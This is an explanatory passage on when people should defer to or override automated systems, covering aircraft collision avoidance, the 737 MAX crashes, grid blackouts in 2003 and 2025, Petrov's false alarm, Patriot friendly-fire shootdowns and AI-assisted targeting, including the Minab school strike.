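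Unlike the crews over Überlingen, these pilots had excellent visibility. The 747's captain could see the DC-10's vapour trail and decided that descending would avoid a collision. Both aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, descended until their crews made violent last-second manoeuvres. The planes passed an estimated 130 feet apart, though Fullbrook (2002) gave the distance as 33 feet. The 747's sudden movements injured 100 people and threw a drinks cart into the space above the cabin ceiling.

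In a report dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, the Japanese investigators said TCAS orders should take precedence over a controller's instructions. In October the German investigators recommended the same rule, whether the controller spoke before, during or after the order. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, approved amended procedures for use from 2003, according to its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). Pilots must now follow the order "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL adds that they must do so even if they think they can see the other aircraft.

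This is close to preemption. The captain of the 747 had his own reasons to descend, including a clear view and a controller who presumably knew about all the traffic in the area. Under the new rule, neither would justify descending.

### Why half-obedience is the worst arrangement

The controller's instruction over Überlingen would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. By the time of the collision, the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below. The TCAS orders would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

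A simplified version of the encounter shows why. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 36 seconds from meeting. Each crew that manoeuvres takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. In the remaining 31 seconds, the aircraft moves 775 feet. TCAS orders aircraft A up and aircraft B down, while a controller tells A to descend and assumes that B will stay level. The vertical distance between them when they meet is:

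| | B obeys TCAS and descends | B stays level |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys TCAS and climbs | 1,550 feet | 775 feet |
| A obeys the controller and descends | 0 feet | 775 feet |

If B stays level, A is equally safe either way. If B obeys TCAS, A has to obey it too. A's crew can't find out in time what B will do, so climbing is the better choice even if they think the controller is as competent as the machine.

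Whether overriding TCAS helps depends on what the other crew does as well as on the pilot's own judgment. The more reliably one crew obeys TCAS, the more dangerous it is for the other to fly against it. A pilot therefore has a reason to obey even if their judgment is as accurate as the computer's.

A rule that everyone must obey the controller would also keep crews from following different plans, so coordination alone does not explain why the machine should have the final word. But that rule would work only if the controller noticed the conflict in time and gave both crews compatible instructions. TCAS orders come late, often after the controller has already lost track of the aircraft, so an order is some evidence that the controller has made a mistake, though TCAS can also issue orders to aircraft that are still properly separated. TCAS also has fresher altitude data and sends both orders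 almost at once. Accuracy and speed are good reasons to prefer the machine's plan, and coordination is the reason not to let each captain choose between the two plans.

The simplified table leaves out the case where B climbs against its order and A would cause a collision by obeying. TCAS can reverse both orders if one crew does the wrong thing, but it did not do so over Überlingen. The version on board could reverse only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in the new direction, and both were descending at almost the same height. According to the FAA, version 7.1 has better reversal logic for such cases. It also replaces the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old order by climbing or descending faster when they should have done so more slowly.

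### How often pilots obey

Pilots still fail to fly many of these orders correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used two methods to judge responses to 1,176 orders that lasted more than eight seconds, taken from a year of radar recordings from core European airspace. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, summarises the results. Eight seconds after the order, 38% of the aircraft were climbing or descending as required under the stricter method, and 55% under the more lenient one. After twelve seconds, the figures were 55% and 54% respectively.

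The two methods differ much more on how often pilots went the wrong way. Eight seconds after the order, the stricter method counted 34% of responses as opposite to it, while the lenient one counted 1%. The lenient method allows for pilots who have to change direction. An aircraft climbing fast when it received an order to descend may still be climbing eight seconds later, even though the pilot has already pushed the nose down.

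The difference matters because a weak response is far less dangerous than one in the opposite direction. In the simplified encounter, if A climbs at half the required rate while B obeys, they still pass more than 1,100 feet apart, but if A descends, they collide. The airlines' trade association, IATA, now recommends the lenient method for monitoring crews. If that method is more accurate, the main problem is slow or weak compliance, and outright disobedience is rare. The study did not examine why pilots respond badly, which radar data cannot show.

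Lack of practice is one plausible reason. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, describe the data as covering nine million flight hours, which works out to roughly one of these longer orders every 7,700 hours. A pilot who flies 850 hours a year would get one about every nine years. The pilot usually has to take over from an autopilot at once, which can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem. Airbus offers functions that reduce the work of obeying by helping crews fly the order through the autopilot or with guidance on their displays.

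### How ACAS X calculates its orders

TCAS relies largely on rules and thresholds that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specified how bad different outcomes are and had a computer work out the best order for each situation. Standards bodies approved the version for large aircraft in 2018. ACAS X uses the same kinds of spoken orders as TCAS and can coordinate with it, so the pilot's duty to obey doesn't change.

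The calculation treats an encounter as a series of decisions about a second apart. A situation, *s*, includes the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time left and any order already in force. For each situation and each possible action *a*, including doing nothing, the computer finds

expected cost of *a* in *s* = immediate cost of *a* + average over the next situations of the lowest expected cost available there.

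Either aircraft may change course, so the average is weighted by how likely each next situation is. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where a collision has a very large cost, and works backwards. It does this long before any flight and stores the results in a table. In the air, ACAS X estimates the current situation, allowing for measurement errors, and looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

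As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an order carries a penalty of 1. If issuing an order now would cut the chance of a collision from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, it reduces the expected collision penalty by 2 points and is worth the 1-point penalty. If waiting another second would hardly raise the risk, waiting is better, because the other aircraft may turn away by itself. Reversing an order carries its own penalty, since contradictory orders confuse crews. Designers can also include the chance that a pilot reacts late or not at all, which seems wise given the European radar data.

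A pilot who obeys ACAS X therefore accepts a judgment about how many unnecessary orders are worth tolerating to prevent one collision. Engineers and regulators make that judgment before the flight, when they have time to argue about it and test its results in millions of simulated encounters.

### Auto GCAS, which takes the controls

A pilot who is unconscious cannot obey the machine. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a page from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

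The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, when a crash is imminent, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and hands back control. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

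Its designers ranked three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control or exceed what the aircraft and pilot can withstand.
2. Do not impede. It must not interfere with flying that the pilot intends.
3. Avoid collisions.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks recovering the aircraft last among the system's priorities, below preventing nuisance warnings, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and nearly all of their low passes are safe. Suppose a fleet makes a million low passes, and ten of them would end in a crash. A system that wrongly takes over on one safe pass in a thousand would interrupt about 1,000 safe passes to prevent at most ten crashes. Some of those interruptions would themselves be dangerous, and pilots would soon want to switch the system off. To avoid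 this, the actual system waits until the last moment at which its manoeuvre can still work, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already.

This order of priorities means accepting that Auto GCAS will fail to prevent some crashes. Even so, the US Air Force introduced it on F-16s in 2014, and by around the start of 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. One of the pilots had passed out, and *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit video of the aircraft recovering without him. It is hard to object to the machine taking control in that case, because the pilot was unable to fly.

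Airliners are a harder case because their pilots rarely lose consciousness or choose to fly close to terrain. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, engineers see no reason why similar technology could not work in airliners, but pilots insist on having final authority.

### MCAS and the single sensor

Pilots' insistence on final authority looks more reasonable after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, the automated Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

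Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high.

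MCAS therefore had less information than the people it was overriding. The pilots had instruments showing the aircraft's attitude, two sets of speed and altitude readings, and a daylight view out of the windows. Their picture was unclear because the same faulty sensor set off a stall warning and made the two sets of readings disagree. But comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have shown that they disagreed, which was a good reason for the system not to act. If each sensor independently gave a dangerous false reading on one flight in 100,000, both would do so on only one flight in ten billion.

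MCAS also broke the first two requirements for Auto GCAS. It put a sound aircraft into a dive and worked against the pilots' attempts to recover. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times, and each time it could start again a few seconds after he stopped. His manuals did not mention MCAS. The Ethiopian crew knew about it and cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. They were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

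Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much. It also allows only one activation each time the sensors show a steep angle, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

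## Power grids that operators see only through computers

The pilots of the 737 MAX could check their instruments against the horizon, but grid operators can't check theirs by looking outside, because power lines cross whole states or countries and voltage is invisible. Almost everything operators know about the grid comes from meters at power plants and substations, which report to the control room every few seconds or minutes. Some readings are wrong or late, and parts of the grid have no meters.

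### How a computer reconstructs the grid

State estimation is the calculation that turns these readings into one consistent picture. The computer has a model of the network, which includes how the lines connect and which switches are closed. For any possible set of voltages across the grid, *x*, the model gives the value *h*ᵢ(*x*) that each meter *i* should show. If the meter actually shows *z*ᵢ, the computer looks for the *x* that gives the smallest total of

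*w*ᵢ × (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))²

over all the meters. The weight *w*ᵢ is larger for more accurate meters, and a meter with twice the typical error usually gets a quarter of the weight. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes this as the traditional method, and *Spectral Initialization and Certification for Power System Angle Estimation* (2026) still treats it as the standard one.

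Suppose lines A and B bring power into a substation and line C carries all of it away. Line A has a meter at each end, and the other lines have one each. All four meters are typically off by about 2 megawatts, so they get equal weight. The true flows are 100 megawatts on A, 60 on B and 160 on C, but one meter on line A is faulty and shows 130.

| Meter | Reading | Best fit to all four | Gap | Best fit without the faulty meter |
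|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, first end | 130 | 112 | 18 | 100 |
| Line A, second end | 100 | 112 | −12 | 100 |
| Line B | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Line C | 160 | 166 | −6 | 160 |

The faulty meter pulls every estimate away from the truth, so the three good meters look slightly wrong too. But the squared gaps add up to 540, and ordinary meter errors would push that total above 24 only about one time in twenty, so the computer detects that something doesn't fit. *pandapower* (2017), a free program for analysing power networks, then divides each gap by its expected size, removes the reading with the largest result and repeats the calculation. Here it removes the faulty meter's reading, and the other three then agree exactly.

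The procedure can fail if the model of the network is wrong. Suppose all four meters work, but a fourth line, which the model shows as switched off, is carrying away 30 megawatts. Line C then carries only 130 megawatts, so the readings don't add up, and the meters on lines B and C look equally suspicious. Removing either one leaves three readings that fit the model perfectly, but the resulting picture of the substation is wrong.

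Operators use the estimate to work out what would happen if any one line or generator failed. This contingency analysis matters because a grid can look healthy while being one failure away from an overload.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. A regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was supposed to warn FirstEnergy of dangers that its own operators might miss. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, interviews and phone transcripts.

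MISO's state estimator failed first. At about 12:15 it produced a result with a mismatch that was too large, because the model showed a line as working when it was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. While looking for the fault, he had turned off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without turning it back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line had failed but the model did not show the failure, so the estimator could not find a solution. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

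FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program seems to have stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no system to warn operators that the alarms had failed. The main server failed at 14:41 and passed the stalled program to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages and restarted the main server. At 15:08 they believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

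Most of FirstEnergy's readings were still correct, but the operators relied on alarms to know which of their many screens to check. Some paper charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid value, which made the grid look steady.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three major lines called Harding–Chamberlin, Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton. Each had touched a tree that had grown too tall, though none was carrying more than its emergency limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People outside the control room noticed some of the effects and phoned. Several calls came from AEP, a neighbouring utility, and one from PJM, the coordinator for AEP's region.

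| Time | Caller and message | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP says Star–South Canton briefly switched off at 14:27 | Has seen nothing at its end |
| 15:19 | AEP says equipment at the site confirms it | Has no alarms, so sees no problem |
| 15:35 | Power plants and other offices report electrical disturbances | Suspects a problem on somebody else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO warns of an overload if Hanna–Juniper fails, unaware that it already has | Still does not grasp how much of its system is down |
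| 15:45 | AEP reports that Star–South Canton is out and other lines are overloaded | Recognises that the line is out |
| 15:56 | PJM reports a dangerous overload on another line, Sammis–Star | Cannot confirm it and thinks AEP has lost major equipment |

AEP was right, but FirstEnergy's confidence made it doubt its own evidence. A minute after the second call, AEP decided to treat that evidence as a "fluke" and looked for a fault in its equipment.

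At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. Investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout, though by 15:46 it might already have been too late. FirstEnergy disconnected no customers and never declared an emergency. The Sammis–Star transmission line failed just before 16:06, and the blackout spread across the north-east within minutes.

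Working alarms might not have been enough, because FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training or other formal preparation for recognising emergencies. The company had written procedures for overloaded lines, which included cutting off customers, but the operators did not follow them because for most of the afternoon they did not know their system might need such measures.

### When operators take silence for safety

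FirstEnergy's operators reasonably gave their alarms some weight against a phone call. Suppose the alarm system is dead on one afternoon in 100 and a particular line fails on one in 20. A neighbour always reports real failures, but when the line is working, it wrongly reports a failure on one afternoon in 1,000. In 100,000 afternoons, about 50 would have a real failure with dead alarms, and about 95 would have a false report. After one call and no alarm, the chance that the alarms are dead is therefore about one in three.

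Now suppose the neighbour checks equipment at the site, and this check wrongly confirms a false report only one time in 20. That leaves about five false reports against 50 real failures, so the chance that the alarms are not working rises to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show why AEP's second call should have counted for much more than its first. FirstEnergy's operators dismissed the calls because no alarm had sounded, even though the calls were evidence that the alarms had stopped working.

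The operators could also have checked without much effort. By 15:19, the Harding–Chamberlin line had been out for almost 15 minutes, and FirstEnergy's system was still collecting data on the state of its switches. Searching the screens would have been slow, but much easier than monitoring the whole grid without alarms.

A wrong answer often gives people something to compare with other evidence. Even a false alarm, a major danger in missile warning, prompts someone to look. The faulty meter in the substation example was easy to find because it disagreed with three others. MISO's analyst noticed the bad result at 12:15 for much the same reason and repaired the model within an hour. The estimator then stopped running, and because it produced nothing that looked wrong, nobody noticed for about an hour and a half.

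Another of MISO's monitoring tools also failed silently. It still treated the Harding–Chamberlin line as working, so it gave no warning that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload. Operators need to be able to tell whether silence means that nothing is wrong or that nothing is being checked. An alarm system could send a test signal every minute to a separate device that sounds if the signal stops. That device should not depend on the same software, since FirstEnergy's backup server failed after taking over the stalled program. A large wall map of the grid, which many control rooms had and FirstEnergy did not, might also have shown which lines were out of service.

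### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. Operators in Spain had too little information about some parts of the grid and too little time to act on the information they had. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in which rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another.

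Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. If too little equipment absorbs it, voltage rises. Generators shut off automatically when the voltage gets too high, and if they had been absorbing reactive power, their loss raises the voltage further.

In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France saw the grid oscillate twice. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. The voltage was still in the normal range at 12:32. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, it then rose quickly, and at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Larger losses followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

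The operators had devices called shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them on by hand. They had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

Grid operators lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reports. Several conventional power plants were supplying less voltage control than the rules required. Many wind and solar plants could not respond to voltage at all, because the rules required them to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Grid companies could barely monitor rooftop solar panels, many of which switched off as voltage rose.

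A better display could have helped before 12:32 by showing that the reserves were low while there was still time to switch on more reactors. It would have helped much less after the Granada transformer disconnected, because the operators then had only 22 seconds. The panel recommended both live displays of the reserves and automatic control of the reactors. Automatic control fits Bainbridge's rule that the response must be automatic when a failure unfolds within seconds.

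Automation has to suit the failure. When high voltage caused the grid to collapse in Spain and Portugal, the automatic systems that cut off customers in an emergency worked as designed. They could not stop the collapse because their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation.

Responsibility for the blackout is disputed. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), pointed out that the first generators disconnected on local networks it does not manage, while voltage on its own network was within limits. After the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) said the findings showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. Even if that is right, the limits left little safety margin. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that level. Some disconnected earlier than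 the rules allowed.

### AI tools and what operators can fall back on

So far, grid companies have mostly used AI for analysis and planning. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026). Planners can spend days checking a connection study before anyone builds anything, so a mistake there is easier to catch than one in a live control room.

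Some projects are moving closer to live decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes tools that would give operators recommendations in real time. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is funding AI for the same kind of support. Kroposki (2025) presents generative AI as the next technology for the control room in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, and notes that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms. A tool that sorted those alarms could save operators a lot of work. It could also repeat FirstEnergy's problem if it wrongly filtered one out, or if it stopped working and operators took the empty screen to mean that nothing was wrong.

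Operators seem to want more automation but have reservations. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries, who considered automation essential as supply became more volatile. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because they had already dealt with outdated systems and too many tools. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

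If the screens fail, operators can still telephone other control rooms and send people to substations, as FirstEnergy did at 15:48, when it was probably too late. During the recovery in Spain and Portugal, however, some local grid companies and power plants lost voice communications. The Iberian panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup communications and measurements that do not depend on public networks. It also recommended regular joint emergency drills, and realistic tests every three years of whether power plants can restart without outside electricity.

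These measures would also help operators work without an AI tool, provided they practise with it switched off. Finding out why the tool failed may be harder. The 2003 investigators could trace the stalled alarms and match them to recorded phone calls, but an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why.

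## Air defence, targeting and meaningful human control

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, had to decide whether to believe it. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right.

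### Petrov's reasons and his luck

Petrov had reasons for his decision beyond the "gut feeling" that Chatham House describes. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), his crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely and expected a real one to involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable. Lange would call most of this novel evidence, because the computer had plausibly not considered it.

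The chance that the alarm was real depended heavily on how many missiles it showed. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was one in 10,000, and only one attack in 100 would begin with a handful of missiles. Suppose faults also produced a small false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm showing five missiles, the chance of a real attack would be about 0.1%. If the screen had instead shown hundreds of missiles, as it would in nearly every real attack, and faults produced such a picture on one night in 10,000, the chance would be about 50%.

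Petrov was therefore lucky that the fault produced only five warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the sun, the satellite and a Montana missile base had lined up so that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, with different clouds setting off successive warnings. On this explanation, there could have been more than five.

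The world probably depended less on that luck than the popular story suggests. The alarm seems to have gone up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov's centre had at least three levels of review above it, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). Soviet leaders also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. At most, they would have issued a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. Ground radar offered another check within minutes, and Physics Today notes that it showed nothing unusual.

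Other officers distrusted the machines too. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. Podvig thinks a catastrophe in 1983 was extremely unlikely, though he adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov's judgment was valuable, but so was a system that gave him and his superiors time to check it.

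### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, displays the results as icons. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base. A Patriot computer in Kuwait classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to respond.

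The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The air defence crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but received no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

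The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also could not query the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

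If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. But the army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system," and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. Waiting would also have been frightening, because a real missile would have hit their own position.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode, so the order caused it to fire.

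The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot units engaged the nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake.

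Even a very accurate classifier can lead to attacks on friendly aircraft. The board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even one dangerous error per million observations would be enough to cause several tragedies. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said the coalition "ruled the skies", so almost any aircraft up there had to be American or British.

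The board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would help only if they also had other evidence to check the system against. Petrov could consult an image, expect a radar report and think about how a nuclear war would start. The crew in Kuwait had only an icon and a transponder that did not respond, and both suggested a threat.

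### How targeting software proposes targets

Air defence crews have little time because something may be about to hit them. People planning an attack usually have more time, but software now lets them plan many more strikes at once. In the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the main program was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how planners click and drag their way through a strike plan in one program, cutting hours or days of work to minutes.

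Such a system performs what engineers call data fusion. It matches images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and database entries to the same place, then uses them together to judge what is there. In the simplest version,

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2.

A clue's strength is how many times more likely the clue is to appear if a building is military than if it is civilian. Suppose the odds that a building is military start at 1 to 4, and a database entry calling it military has a strength of 20. The odds become 5 to 1, or about 83%. Now suppose an analyst confirms the target after reading the same database. This adds no new evidence, but if the system treats it as a second independent clue with a strength of 20, the odds rise to 100 to 1, or about 99%.

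Something like this may have happened at Minab in southern Iran, where a strike on the first day of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Klare puts the deaths at more than 170, mostly students, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. According to Air Force Times, the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

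Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike and blamed outdated targeting data. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. But Semafor notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with older ones. A person could therefore approve the strike without providing an independent check.

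AI's role is less clear. Semafor's sources blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Particle News, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, acknowledged "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that people had approved the strike.

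Two later accounts suggest that there were warnings before the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant systems did not communicate. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If so, people overrode the software's recommendation to check the intelligence, which is not automation bias.

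### Review time and error rates

There is less public evidence about review time than about planning time. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven, aiming to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With Maven, about 20 people could do work that had once needed some 2,000. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, with one person handling each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. This figure is based on an ambition from exercises rather than a measurement from Iran, but it is close to the minute the Patriot crew had.

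Accuracy depends heavily on conditions. In 2024 Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. Those figures are old, and newer software may do much better. They also measure only how well objects are recognised in images, which is one step in choosing a target. A system could recognise every building at Minab and still have the wrong record of who used it.

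The best-known figures on how long people spend reviewing a machine's targets, and how often the machine is wrong, come from Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a suspected militant by a system called Lavender. His sources said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong. The Israeli military disputes this account and denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

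If Abraham's sources are right, the short review time was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male catches cases where the system has marked a woman by mistake, but not cases where it has marked the wrong man, so another minute spent on the same check would not have helped much. A reviewer needs time to look for evidence that the target is wrong, and permission to reject it.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

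### What makes human control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It argued that people must control individual attacks, and that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates a target is not enough if the person does not understand the situation. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out purely formal approval, which is also a problem for civilian laws on automated decisions.

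The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: its actions must be traceable to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

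Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a well-tested automatic system could meet both. A system could also fail both even if a person presses the button. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine, so an assessment of a Patriot battery should also cover its crew, its rules and its connection to headquarters.

On the night the Tornado was lost, the battery failed the tracking condition. Its commanders wanted it to destroy incoming missiles and spare friendly aircraft. It could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft as long as the aircraft's transponder worked. Without that signal, a friendly aircraft descending at a certain speed and angle could produce the same icon as a missile and lead to the same decision to fire. The Tornado's published return route and knowledge of what Iraq was likely to fire could have distinguished the two, but neither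 affected the decision.

Tracing is harder to judge. The crew fired, but their training had not prepared them for false alarms, and they lacked information about the wider situation. Engineers knew the classification criteria but could not have known that this battery would arrive without its communications equipment. Officials had seen IFF perform badly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Each group understood part of the danger, but it's not clear that anyone understood enough to be responsible for the whole. The official US investigation found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

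A senior officer who knew about the IFF failures and approved the deployment might satisfy the condition, but only if that officer also understood how strongly the automatic classification relied on IFF. Otherwise, people looking for one responsible person can end up blaming whoever was nearest. Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for flaws in the satellite system, even though he had caught its error.

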